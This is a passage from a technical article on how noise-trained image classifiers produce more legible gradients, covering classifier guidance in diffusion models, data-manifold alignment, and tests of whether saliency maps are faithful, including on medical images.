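where E[x|z] is the expected clean image given the noisy one. It is also the best possible denoised version of z, judged by squared error. The same steps within one class give (E[x|z,c] − z)/σ². Subtracting one from the other removes z and leaves

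∇ log p(c|z) = (E[x|z,c] − E[x|z])/σ²

The gradient is the difference between two denoised images, one made knowing the class and one made without knowing it.

Such a difference tends to look like an object because both denoised images are averages over realistic pictures that could lie behind z. Subtracting one from the other cancels whatever they share, including the noise in z. Details that vary randomly among the pictures, such as the position of individual hairs, mostly vanish within each average. If z shows a vague brown shape and the class is "terrier", the average for that class has something like a muzzle where the other has only a smudge, so the gradient shows the muzzle. It would also show grass or a photographer's watermark if these were correlated with the class in the data.

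This account also better explains the single-sample pictures. The ideal classifier's gradient at one noisy image is already an average over many clean images, so it needs no further averaging when used to generate images.

### How the noise level decides what the difference contains

The two-feature classifier from the SmoothGrad section illustrates the formula. Its features were a broad patch, with class means of ±1 and standard deviation 1, and a faint speckle pattern, with class means of ±0.01 and standard deviation 0.01. With two classes, the logit's gradient is the difference between the two classes' denoised images, divided by σ². For a feature with class means ±μ and standard deviation s, the denoised values differ by 2μσ²/(s² + σ²).

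| Noise level σ | Difference in the broad patch | Difference in the speckle | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.0002 | (2, 198) |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | (1.98, 1.98) |
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | (1, 0.02) |

The gradients agree with the earlier formula. With very weak noise, z determines both features almost exactly, so knowing the class hardly changes either denoised value. The small change is mostly in the speckle, and dividing by a tiny σ² makes it enormous. With strong noise, knowing the class adds real information about the broad patch, which then dominates the gradient.

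Something similar may explain why Kaur and colleagues got single objects with σ = 1 and scattered features with σ = 0.25. Weak noise leaves the picture's layout visible, so the label adds only local texture. Strong noise hides the layout too, so the label helps determine where a whole animal would be. In the limit of very strong noise, z carries no information and the difference is the average image of the class minus the average of all images, which would be a faint blur.

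Thiry and Guth describe the gradient of an ordinary classifier as the limit as σ goes to zero, and warn that this limit may be unstable. They also built a single network that classifies images and denoises them through its gradient. It reached 96.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.5% for a standard network, and resisted adversarial changes better. But in their example, with a noise level of 50 on a 0–255 pixel scale, they had to magnify the difference between the two denoised images 500 times to make it visible. They conclude that the label was not very informative in that case. The difference may also be small because it depends entirely on the classifying part of the network, which they trained only on noise up to 20. The network also generated worse images than standard image generators do.

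The formula doesn't fully account for the image-generation experiments. It gives the gradient of a log probability or of a difference between logits, but Kaur and colleagues followed the gradient of a single logit, which can include an extra function common to all classes. The formula also doesn't explain why they found that the logit gave better images than cross-entropy.

The formula also describes the gradient at a noisy image, while people usually draw sensitivity maps for clean ones. If a network was trained only on images with noise of length 194, its gradient at a clean image depends on how it extrapolates. Evaluation noise may therefore have helped Kaur and colleagues independently of averaging, by giving the network inputs like those it was trained on.

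### Pang's gradient-alignment theorem

Pang and colleagues offer a different theoretical explanation. They keep the network fixed and ask how fast its average cross-entropy changes as the noise variance σ² increases. If q(c|z) is the network's probability for the correct class, the rate is

½ × average of ∇ log q(c|z) · ∇ log p(z|c)

The proof treats the spread of the noise as heat flow and then integrates by parts. For weak noise, training with noise is therefore ordinary training plus a term equal to σ² times this rate. The term is smallest when the network's gradient points against the score of the class. Pang and colleagues interpret this as an alignment between the classifier and the data, and as evidence that robust training resembles learning to generate images. They present the explanation as only a suggestion.

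The sign is awkward for this reading. In the exact formula for the ideal classifier, the class's score appears with a plus sign, so the gradient should lean towards it. Putting the ideal classifier into the theorem resolves the conflict. By Bayes' rule, ∇ log p(z|c) equals ∇ log p(c|z) + ∇ log p(z). The second part contributes nothing on average, because the class probabilities always add up to one and their gradients cancel. The rate is then

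½ × average of |∇ log p(c|z)|²

which is never negative. For two classes, this is exactly the penalty that Bishop derived for cross-entropy in 1995. So the theorem describes a pressure that shrinks the gradient, and the ideal classifier still ends up with a gradient that leans towards the class's score on average. It confirms that weak noise acts as a gradient penalty, but it doesn't explain why the remaining gradient looks like an object. The difference of denoised images explains that better.

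Pang and colleagues note that the alignment can't be perfect, because the gradients of the class probabilities must sum to zero, while those of the class densities need not. They also propose a way to strengthen the effect without stronger noise. They subtract a fraction γ of the clean-image error from the noisy-image error and rescale the result, which multiplies the extra term by 1/(1 − γ), or by ten when γ = 0.9. By the argument above, this would act much like a larger gradient penalty.

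### Classifier guidance

Image generation puts the same gradients to practical use. A diffusion model starts from pure Gaussian noise and removes a little of it at a time, using a network trained to denoise, until a realistic picture remains. In 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alexander Nichol steered this process towards a chosen class with the gradient of a separate classifier, a method called classifier guidance. *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* (2026) gives the reasoning, which is the Bayes' rule equation from above rearranged:

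∇ log p(z|c) = ∇ log p(z) + γ ∇ log p(c|z)

The first term on the right comes from the diffusion model and the second from the classifier. The equation is exact when γ = 1. Larger values of γ steer the images more strongly towards the class, making them more convincing but less varied.

The generator uses the classifier's gradient at every stage, beginning when the picture is nearly all noise, so the classifier has to work on noisy images. Mathematically, the classifier also has to estimate p(c|z), the probability of the class given the noisy picture, which changes with the noise level. Guidance classifiers therefore train on images with every amount of noise the generator uses, and usually receive the noise level as an extra input.

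In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small image classifier to recognise faces labelled female in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained one on clean images and the other on images noised as in a diffusion model with 400 steps. The accuracy of the classifier trained on clean images fell to chance before a quarter of the steps had passed. Under their noise schedule, an image at that point still has 88% of its contrast, with noise of standard deviation 0.48 added. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for these models, that corresponds to σ of about 0.27 on the scale Kaur and colleagues used, close to their weakest setting.

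They also compared the gradients at neighbouring steps, using the same noise pattern at slightly different strengths, and divided the change in the gradient by the change in the image. The gradient of the classifier trained on clean images was far less stable. This measure depends on the gradient's size as well as its direction, because dividing all of a network's logits by ten would also divide its score by ten. But the classifier trained on clean images also failed when it guided the generator directly, pushing the pictures so far off course that the process produced no usable images.

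### Repairing the gradient without retraining

Vaeth and colleagues then gave the clean-trained classifier the diffusion model's one-step estimate of the finished picture instead of the noisy picture. This restored most of the classifier's accuracy and made its gradient much steadier, though still less steady than that of the noise-trained classifier. This method also takes much more memory, because the gradient has to pass back through the diffusion model.

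Backpropagating through the denoiser probably removes some of the speckle from the gradient. By the chain rule, it multiplies the classifier's gradient by the matrix of the denoiser's derivatives. Thiry and Guth examined this matrix for their own denoiser. It amplified patterns that followed the large shapes in the image, by factors of 2 to 2.7 for the strongest three, and multiplied some structureless speckle patterns by less than 0.0001. A denoiser of this kind would filter speckle out of any gradient that passes through it. The denoiser learned this from noisy images, so the remedy still relies on training with noise, but in the denoiser instead of the classifier.

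The other remedy was a running average of the gradients, which keeps 99% of the previous average at each step and adds 1% of the new gradient. This makes neighbouring gradients similar by construction, so the generated images are better evidence than the improved stability score, which is weak evidence. Vaeth and colleagues judged the images by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features an Inception network computes for generated and real images, with lower scores being better. Against real images of the target class, guidance with both remedies scored 13.9, better than guidance with the noise-trained classifier.

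On an artificial set of sports ball pictures, with baseballs as the target, guidance raised the share of generated images that the guiding classifier accepted from 30% to 91% and cut their distance to real baseball pictures from 155 to 18.5. The acceptance rate is weak evidence on its own because the same classifier was used to guide the images and to evaluate them, a problem the distance measure doesn't have.

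### Why noise training alone is not enough

A classifier can assign noisy images to the right class and still have a poor gradient. Cross-entropy depends on the classifier's output only through the predicted probabilities, which a tiny, fast ripple hardly changes. Adding the ripple 0.01 sin(1000a) from the two-pixel example to a two-class logit raises the average cross-entropy of an ideal classifier by at most about 0.000006, even though the ripple can change the gradient greatly. Training with noise makes the function that the network should learn smooth, but it does very little to remove an error this small.

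*Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) proves by example that a classifier can have a small classification error and still give severely misaligned guidance. For classifiers that are smooth enough, though, the mean squared error of the guidance is roughly proportional to ε times the number of input dimensions, where ε² is the average error in the class probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The paper shows that this dependence on ε can't be improved, so cutting the guidance error tenfold may require cutting the classification error a hundredfold.

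Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, saw the problem in Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier, which was trained on noisy ImageNet images. They set the noise level to zero and followed the classifier's gradient from clean photographs towards other classes, and much of what appeared was speckle. This is close to the combination missing from Kaur and colleagues' experiment, which is generating images from a noise-trained network without evaluation noise. The difference is that this classifier receives the noise level as an input, so it can behave like an ordinary network when that level is zero, whatever it has learned for noisier images.

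Kawar and colleagues trained a replacement classifier on images with both Gaussian noise and a small adversarial change, and used it to guide the same diffusion model. The table gives the results for 50,000 generated images. Precision is the share of generated images that look realistic, and recall is the share of the variety in real images that the generated ones cover.

| Guidance | Precision | Recall | FID |
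|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.65 | 5.91 |
| Noise-trained classifier | 0.78 | 0.59 | 2.97 |
| Classifier with noise and adversarial training | 0.82 | 0.56 | 2.85 |

Training with noise alone gave 96% of the total improvement in FID. However, FID may be misleadingly good when the classifier's gradient is speckled. Kawar and colleagues report that other researchers had suspected guidance of working partly as an adversarial attack on the Inception network used to compute FID, which would lower the score without making the pictures look better. They therefore also asked people to compare 200 pairs of images. The new classifier was favoured in 40.4% of the answers and the old one in 32.4%, with the rest undecided. The preference was real but modest, considering how different the two classifiers' gradients looked.

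### Guidance in 2026

Recent work trains the gradient directly instead of assuming it will be accurate. Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, use a classifier to correct a flow model, which is related to a diffusion model and moves noise towards images along smooth paths. The classifier learns to distinguish images on the flow model's path from images on a better path, found by running the flow model backwards from real pictures. The classifier's gradient then pushes the flow model towards the better path.

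They trained this classifier adversarially and added a second term to the training loss. This term rewards the classifier when, for an image with a little Gaussian noise added, its gradient points in the direction that would remove the noise. Ordinary training with noise rewards only the correct class and doesn't train the gradient directly. When they left out the adversarial training, the gradients became unstable and further correction steps helped inconsistently. Without the second term, the gradients were small and further steps didn't help.

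On CIFAR-10, the classifier lowered the generator's FID from 4.34 to 3.57 with one correction step and to 3.47 with five. But a network trained to output the correcting direction instead of a class reached 3.45 with one step and 3.37 with eleven. Each of its steps also takes half as many network evaluations, because it needs no differentiation. Bojan and colleagues used only this second network for their larger experiment on ImageNet.

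Classifier-free guidance, the most common alternative to classifier guidance, also avoids differentiating a classifier. A single diffusion model learns to denoise both with and without the class label, and the generator moves further along the difference between its two predictions. Up to scale, this is the difference of denoised images from the formula above, computed directly. *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* notes that moving too far along it makes the images less realistic and oversaturates their colours.

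Separate classifiers remain useful for steering a generator towards something it never learned as a label. However, *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that methods using off-the-shelf classifiers still often get weak or misaligned gradients, especially when the noise is strong. Its own method steers the generator without classifier gradients, using directions computed in advance from the generator's internal activations and from statistics of each class.

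## How much noise: CIFAR-10 networks from weak to excessive smoothing

Most of the experiments so far compared one noise level with none, or compared a few levels by eye. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, measured the effects of regularization at strengths from almost none to far too much. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, with randomized smoothing and with adversarial training, using ten random seeds. They use "randomized smoothing" to mean training with input noise, which minimises the network's average cross-entropy on noisy images.

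They propose that such networks have legible gradients because the networks respond to changes along the data manifold and hardly at all to changes that lead off it.

### Finding the manifold with an autoencoder

Nobody has a formula for the manifold of CIFAR-10 photographs, so Srinivas and colleagues estimated it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image, here from 3,072 values to 128, and then reconstructs it. A small change in one of the 128 values moves the reconstruction in a direction in image space, which backpropagation computes. Together the 128 directions span the tangent space, the flat space that touches the manifold at that image. Any change to the image is the sum of a part inside the tangent space and a part perpendicular to it.

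To measure a network's sensitivity, they drew random noise, kept only one of these two parts, scaled it to a fixed length, and added it to the image. They then recorded how far the network's outputs moved.

To measure legibility without looking at thousands of maps, they compared each map with the score of the data at a noise level of σ = 0.5, computed from a diffusion model's denoised images. They used LPIPS for the comparison, which passes two pictures through an older image classifier, AlexNet, and measures how much its internal activations differ. LPIPS matches human judgements of similarity well.

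### Three regimes

All three training methods gave curves of the same shape, which Srinivas and colleagues divide into three regimes.

| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Map's similarity to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | High, but falling | Steady | High | Low, but rising |
| Bayes-aligned | Low | Steady | High | Highest |
| Excessive | Very low | Falling | Falls steeply | Falling |

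The middle regime is named after the Bayes-optimal classifier, which gives the true probability of every class. Adversarial training on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels produced the same rise and fall in similarity.

So more smoothing does not always make a map more legible. The maps here were most legible while the networks were still accurate, and they deteriorated once accuracy collapsed. This partly answers the worry about the 2017 pictures that a cleaner map might simply come from a worse classifier.

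The curves say less about where the gradient points. Srinivas and colleagues count a network as robust off the manifold once perturbations off it change the output less than equally long perturbations along it. But there are 2,944 directions off the estimated manifold and only 128 along it, so a random perturbation off it is much less likely to hit a direction that matters. If the output is nearly linear over the perturbation, the two sensitivities are equal when

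|g_on|²/128 = |g_off|²/2944

where g_on and g_off are the parts of the gradient along the manifold and off it. At that point only 4% of the gradient's squared length lies along the manifold, which is what a completely random vector would have. For half of it to lie there, perturbations along the manifold would have to change the output about 4.8 times as much as perturbations off it. Passing the crossing point therefore shows that the gradient is better aligned than chance, but it could still lie mostly off the manifold.

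Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of the gradient lies along the data manifold. They generated handwritten digits from an autoencoder, so they knew the manifold exactly. It had 10 dimensions in a space of 1,024, so a random vector would have about 0.1 of its length in the tangent space. The average was 0.31 for an ordinary network's gradient and 0.68 for an adversarially trained network's. That is a large improvement, but the squares of the parallel and perpendicular parts add up to one, so a gradient with 0.68 along the manifold still has about 0.73 perpendicular to it. They did not test training noise, though SmoothGrad also moved the maps towards the tangent space on all six of their data sets.

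They also tested whether people prefer the part of a map that lies along the manifold, in its tangent space. Participants who saw both parts of digit maps chose this part all 580 times. On CIFAR-10, participants judged that maps multiplied by the image highlighted the object better than raw gradients, which lay less along the manifold, by 217 to 36. The CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence because some of the edges in the multiplied maps may come from the image itself.

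### What the theory proves

Srinivas and colleagues prove that a network is robust off the manifold exactly when its gradient lies along the manifold, provided the noise is very weak. As in Bishop's calculation, the average squared change in the output is σ²|g|² for the full noise, and it is σ²|g_off|² for the part off the manifold. Dividing one by the other gives

|g_off|²/|g|²

which is the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. This is correct, but it is close to saying the same thing twice. It doesn't explain why training with noise should reduce that share, or why a gradient along the manifold should make sense to a person. Srinivas and colleagues state both of these as hypotheses.

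The main argument for the effect of training starts from the gradient penalty. The two parts of the gradient are perpendicular, so |g|² = |g_on|² + |g_off|², and the penalty applies equally to both. But the training images lie on the manifold, so the network needs only g_on to tell the classes apart. A moderate penalty should therefore remove mostly g_off, which doesn't affect accuracy, and only a strong one should shrink g_on enough to reduce accuracy. This predicts the three regimes in the right order.

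The argument assumes that a network can change one part of its gradient without changing the other, but in a deep network the same weights affect both. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have only experimental evidence that robust training makes networks robust off the manifold, and no rigorous explanation of why it does.

Later work sometimes states the result more strongly. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) cites it as showing that the gradients of suitably robust classifiers are "forced" to lie approximately along the manifold. This is true of any network that is already much more robust off the manifold than on it, but it is still unclear why ordinary robust training produces such a network. *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* (Geyer et al., 2023) provides some evidence for a link in the other direction, finding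 that aligning a network's gradients with a few main directions of variation in the data made it more robust to adversarial changes.

### The gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier

Srinivas and colleagues also claim that the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier lies along the manifold. The gradient for a class is that class's score minus a weighted average of the scores of all classes. They argue that each score lies along the manifold, so the gradient does too.

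This argument has a gap. If all the data lie exactly on a thin manifold, the class probabilities are undefined everywhere else, so Srinivas and colleagues blur the data with noise. But off the manifold, the score of the blurred distribution points back towards it rather than along it. The conclusion still holds if the manifold is flat, for a different reason. By the earlier formula for ideal noise-trained classifiers, the gradient is proportional to the difference between two denoised images. Each is an average of clean images, so both lie in the flat manifold and their difference lies along it. This should hold approximately on a gently curved manifold.

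They also claim that the gradient is zero on distractors, parts of the image that are statistically independent of the class. In their proof, the distractor contributes the same amount to every class's score and cancels out. This requires the distractor to also be independent of the rest of the image within each class, which their definition omits.

For example, a classifier might have to distinguish white balls from grey ones in varying light. Pixel a lies on the ball, and its brightness is the ball's shade plus the light level. Pixel b lies on the background, and its brightness is the light level alone. Pixel b is independent of the class, so it counts as a distractor. But the best classifier uses a − b, which removes the effect of the light, and its gradient is as large for b as for a. A faithful map would therefore highlight the background, which a person would probably take as a mistake.

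### A pixel that is always zero

The argument about training is easiest to see in a linear model with two pixels. Pixel a is informative, and training gives it a weight of 1. Pixel b is in a corner that is black (value zero) in every image, and its random starting weight is 3.

Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the slope of the error with respect to that weight. For squared error, the slope for pixel b's weight is 2(y − t)b, which is zero because b is zero. Ordinary training therefore leaves the weight at 3, and the sensitivity map shows the useless pixel three times as bright as the useful one.

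Training noise gives pixel b random values, and in a linear model this adds exactly σ²w² to the average error for each weight w. The slope of the average error with respect to pixel b's weight is now 2σ²w, so on average a step of size η multiplies the weight by 1 − 2ησ². With η = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the factor is 0.998. The weight falls from 3 to about 0.4 after 1,000 steps and to about 0.0001 after 5,000. Pixel a keeps 99% of its weight if its variance is 1.

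Removing the weight on pixel b does not reduce accuracy, because the pixel is always zero in the data and contributes nothing whether its weight is 3 or 0. The original map correctly showed that lighting up the corner would have changed the output, but no image in the data would trigger that response.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that something similar happens in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units when the data lie in a linear subspace and only the hidden layer's weights are trained. Training leaves the parts of those weights perpendicular to the subspace at their random starting values. With standard starting weights, if half the units are active and the data leave half of all input directions unused, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the subspace has a length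 of at least about 0.35 with high probability, however long training continues.

Smaller starting weights reduce this leftover gradient. Weight decay does too, because it multiplies the unused weights by a constant slightly below one at every step, as noise does in the linear example. However, Adebayo and colleagues' protein experiments showed that weight decay and noise are not interchangeable in deep networks.

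### Problems with the reference score

The similarity curves depend on what Srinivas and colleagues chose as the reference, and there are several reasons to be careful with it.

The reference score is for noisy data, with σ = 0.5. An ideal classifier trained on noisy images has a gradient made from scores of noisy data, so we should expect some resemblance regardless of what happens off the manifold. The peak in similarity might mark the training noise that best matches the reference's noise, rather than the classifier closest to Bayes-optimal. Repeating the comparison with a different σ in the reference would show whether the peak moves. The objection is weaker for the gradient penalty and adversarial training, which add no Gaussian noise to the training images and still gave a peak.

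Before running the LPIPS comparison, they also chose σ as the noise level at which the diffusion model's score looked best. This makes the curves a reasonable measure of legibility, but not of faithfulness. The score describes the whole image, including the background, so a classifier that correctly ignored the background would be less similar to it.

For CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues added up the gradients of all ten logits and compared the sum with the score. Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, so training does not determine this sum. They got qualitatively the same results from the predicted class's logit alone, but that logit can also include a function common to all classes. Part of what they compared with the score may therefore have no effect on the network's decisions.

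### The letter A

In one test that doesn't use the score, they made 56-by-28-pixel pictures, each with an MNIST digit in one half and the letter "A" in the other, and placed the letter above or below the digit at random. The letter was the same in every picture and carried no information about the digit. They then added noise to only the digit or only the letter and compared how much each changed the output.

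An ordinary ResNet-18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. An adversarially trained one was much less sensitive to the letter relative to the digit, and its gradients were more legible. This supports the idea that robust training concentrates a network's sensitivity on the informative part of the image. But Srinivas and colleagues did not run this test on a network trained with noise, so the evidence for training with noise is only indirect. The test is also easy, because the letter is unrelated to the digit except in position. It could not reveal a case like the two balls, where a good classifier needs the distractor.

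### The cost in useful detail

Ignoring the corner pixel lost no information because it never varied. Real images contain many patterns that vary only slightly, and an autoencoder that compresses each image to 128 numbers will treat some of them as off the manifold. Melamed and colleagues calculated that 98 principal directions hold 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10 and 216 hold 95%. A linear code of 128 numbers would therefore lose between 5 and 10% of the variance. An autoencoder is not linear and may lose less, but some of what it loses is still real detail.

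Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* that classifiers can need this detail. They count any low-variance feature as off the manifold, even if it is informative. Their example is telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most cases, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. Only the presence of a beak, a low-variance feature, settles those cases.

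They also explain why ordinary training handles low-variance features badly. The error has the highest curvature with respect to the weights on high-variance features, which limits the safe size of a training step. Steps that small make little progress on the weights for low-variance features, so the network learns about beaks more slowly than about wings. Its decision boundary ends up so close to the data that a small change to an image can cross it. Training for much longer, or with methods that adjust for the curvature, made their networks considerably more robust.

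This is nearly the opposite of the remedy in the other papers, because the network becomes robust by making better use of a feature off the manifold. Training noise large enough to hide the beak would teach the network to ignore it, just as the earlier two-feature classifier learned to ignore the faint speckle. The map would look simpler, but the network would misclassify hummingbirds. Whether noise removes leftover weights or useful evidence depends on how large the noise is compared with the informative differences in the data. Knowing whether a direction lies on or off an estimated manifold isn't enough to predict which it will remove.

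### Shapes, textures and unfamiliar images

Noise hides fine texture, among other details. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) tested how training with noise affects whether a classifier relies on shape or texture. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with noise as in a diffusion model, fading each image and adding Gaussian noise with a variance drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, on pixel values from 0 to 1. They then showed it images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a bottle with the texture of a bear. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape, among those that follow either the shape or the texture, and it averages 96% for people.

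They also measured accuracy on 17 sets of unfamiliar images, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs.

| Network | Shape bias | Accuracy on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 56% |
| Noise in training | 57% | 57% |
| Noise in training and on the test images | 78% | 43% |

Training noise nearly tripled the shape bias without lowering accuracy on unfamiliar images. Accuracy fell only when Jaini and colleagues also added noise to the images being classified. The noise-trained network trained for 300 passes through the data instead of the usual 90, so some of the difference between the first two rows could come from longer training.

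They did not draw sensitivity maps. But if a network relies more on shape, its map should show more outline and less texture, and would accurately reflect a classifier that works differently from the ordinary one. The accuracy lost to training noise also varies between settings. Nielsen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost accuracy even on familiar kinds of images, although its training noise was weaker than much of what Jaini and colleagues used.

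### A noise-trained classifier as a training target

Networks trained with noise may also remain more sensitive to fine detail than a legible map suggests. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers adversarially and added a loss term that pulled their internal activations towards those of a second, fixed network. A diffusion model worked well as the fixed network. To test whether its benefit came only from having been trained on noisy images, they replaced it with a classifier with the same architecture, trained on images with noise of σ = 0.1.

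| Fixed network | Accuracy under adversarial attack |
|---|---|
| None | 63.35% |
| Noise-trained classifier | 62.62% |
| Diffusion model | 64.09% |

Using the noise-trained classifier as the target gave slightly worse results than using no target. Huang and colleagues also split the input gradients into coarse and fine patterns. Using the diffusion model as the target reduced the gradient overall, while using the noise-trained classifier increased sensitivity to medium- and high-frequency patterns, the range where speckle appears. They conclude that learning to denoise produces the useful features and that noisy inputs alone are not enough. In support, they cite Jaini and colleagues as finding that training with noise harms accuracy on unfamiliar images, but in that experiment the harm appeared only when the test images were noisy.

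The result is compatible with noise-trained networks having cleaner maps. Huang and colleagues measured the gradients of the networks that learned from the noise-trained classifier, not those of the classifier. Their baseline was an adversarially trained network, whose gradients were already much smoother than an ordinary network's. Their noise was also weak, with a σ one fifth of that in Srinivas and colleagues' reference score. A classifier trained with this noise might have a cleaner map than an ordinary network and still pass on more fine-grained sensitivity to the networks that learn from it than adversarial training alone would leave.

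## Medical images and whether clearer maps are more faithful

A doctor who sees a heatmap highlight a tumour will probably trust the diagnosis more, even if the network based it on something else. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* warns against treating a heatmap's resemblance to the lesion as an evaluation. Nielsen and colleagues tested faithfulness directly, using medical images among others, to find out whether networks that resist noise are also easier to explain.

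### Three networks and four data sets

The medical images came from MedMNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. PathMNIST shows colon tissue in nine classes, DermaMNIST shows skin lesions in seven, and BloodMNIST shows blood cells in eight. Nielsen and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-18, one with input noise at 5 decibels, and a Bayesian version whose weights are probability distributions instead of single numbers. The Bayesian network passes a mean and a covariance through every layer, so its output includes an estimate of its uncertainty. The table gives the validation accuracies.

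| Data set | Ordinary | Noise-trained | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 70% | 68% |
| PathMNIST | 85% | 86% | 76% |
| DermaMNIST | 73% | 73% | 72% |
| BloodMNIST | 92% | 93% | 84% |

Training with noise lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but didn't lower it on the medical sets, where colours and large shapes were presumably enough to tell the classes apart. Shrinking the pictures to 28 pixels had already removed much of the fine structure a pathologist would look at, so noise might reduce accuracy more on full-size scans. The DermaMNIST results are especially weak evidence, because about two-thirds of its images belong to one class. Still, equal accuracy with and without noise makes the medical sets useful for comparing maps, since a clearer map can't simply be the result of a less accurate classifier.

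### Deletion and insertion

Nielsen and colleagues ran the deletion and insertion tests on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, removing or restoring each map's highest-ranked pixels in steps of 5%, up to 45% of the image. With a good map, accuracy falls quickly during deletion, giving a low curve, and rises quickly during insertion, giving a high one. They compared each method with a map of random numbers.

The two tests gave nearly opposite rankings. GradCAM weights the channels of an internal layer by their average gradient and adds them up. On deletion, it came last of the six methods for the ordinary and Bayesian networks and fifth for the noise-trained one, but on insertion it came first for all three. It did worse than the random map on deletion and was the only method to beat the random map on insertion. Integrated gradients came first or second on deletion and last or second-last on insertion.

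One likely reason is that both tests partly measure how scattered the brightest pixels are. Deleting scattered pixels covers the whole picture in specks, which may disrupt the network's processing of every part of it, while deleting a compact region leaves the rest intact. Inserting a compact region can restore something recognisable, but inserting scattered pixels restores only specks. A scattered map would therefore do well on deletion and badly on insertion, whether or not it was faithful. This can't be the full explanation, because the random map is the most scattered, yet most methods beat it on deletion.

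The specks also give the network input unlike anything it has learned to handle. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied this in *AttributionLab* with networks whose weights they set by hand, so that they knew which pixels mattered. One network counted the pixels of certain colours to find the most common one. They then added channels that reacted unpredictably to any colour outside the designed set, to imitate a trained network's response to unfamiliar input. Tests that alter pixels were unreliable in this setting. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) ran the deletion test on real networks for more than 15 methods, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and replacing pixels with black, noise, local averages and other values. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement.

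Nielsen and colleagues cite *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) as having found the same contradiction, but the contradiction in that study was between networks. GradCAM was among its top three methods on both deletion and insertion. The GradCAM results may differ because Nielsen and colleagues used the first convolutional layer, whereas GradCAM normally uses the last, which gives a coarse map.

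### Confidence and the comparison of networks

Nourelahi and colleagues tested nine map methods on 12 ImageNet networks. Ten were ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five architectures, and the other two were trained on a mixture of real and adversarial images. The adversarially trained networks consistently scored better on deletion and the ordinary ones on insertion, because the two kinds differed in confidence. An ordinary ResNet-50 gave its chosen class an average probability of 0.89, while the adversarially trained one gave 0.56.

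For example, suppose two networks have identical maps, but one gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5. If both probabilities fall to zero in a straight line during deletion, the average heights of the curves are 0.45 and 0.25. Lower is better on deletion, so the less confident network scores better. Insertion follows the same lines in reverse and gives the same averages, but higher is better, so the more confident network scores better. Confidence alone causes both differences. Across the real networks, average confidence and average deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88, and Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either test to compare networks whose confidence differs.

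None of the 12 networks was trained with Gaussian noise, but the same problem should arise for networks that were. In the earlier two-feature example, training with σ = 0.1 lowered the logit of a typical input from 4 to 2, which lowers its predicted probability from 0.98 to 0.88.

*Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* tries to correct for this by also reporting how far the average of the deletion curve lies below each model's starting probability. In the example, that drop is 0.45 for the confident network and 0.25 for the other, so the correction reverses the bias instead of removing it. Dividing each drop by the network's starting probability would give 0.5 for both. Nielsen and colleagues measured accuracy instead of probability, which makes confidence less of a problem, but networks can still differ in how accurate they remain when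 pixels are missing.

### Adding the map to the image

Nielsen and colleagues designed the EvalAttAI test to avoid replacing pixels. Each step adds one tenth of the map to the image, and accuracy should fall quickly if the map is faithful. Only the raw gradient and SmoothGrad consistently beat a random map. No network was more faithful than the others across all methods and data sets. The noise-trained network did better than the ordinary one for some combinations of method and data set and worse for others. With the raw gradient, the Bayesian network consistently did best, and Nielsen and colleagues concluded that such networks are more explainable. They found no compelling evidence that robust networks in general are more explainable, although the maps of robust networks look more plausible.

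Whether this test can compare networks depends on the effect of adding the map to the image, which depends on the map's sign. Adding the gradient of the correct class's logit would raise that logit, at least for small steps, and should not reduce accuracy. The fall in accuracy makes sense if the map is instead the gradient of the training error, which points in roughly the opposite direction. The test is then a simple adversarial attack that moves the image in the direction that raises the error fastest.

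Training with noise gives a network some protection against such attacks. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) cites several earlier studies that connect resistance to random noise with resistance to adversarial changes. So if accuracy falls slowly, the map may be bad or the network may be hard to attack.

The two-feature classifier shows how large this effect can be. Both versions are linear, so each gradient describes its classifier perfectly. The table shows what happens when an input starts at the mean of its class and moves along the gradient in the direction that lowers the logit.

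| | Ordinary | Trained with σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 200) | (1.98, 1.98) |
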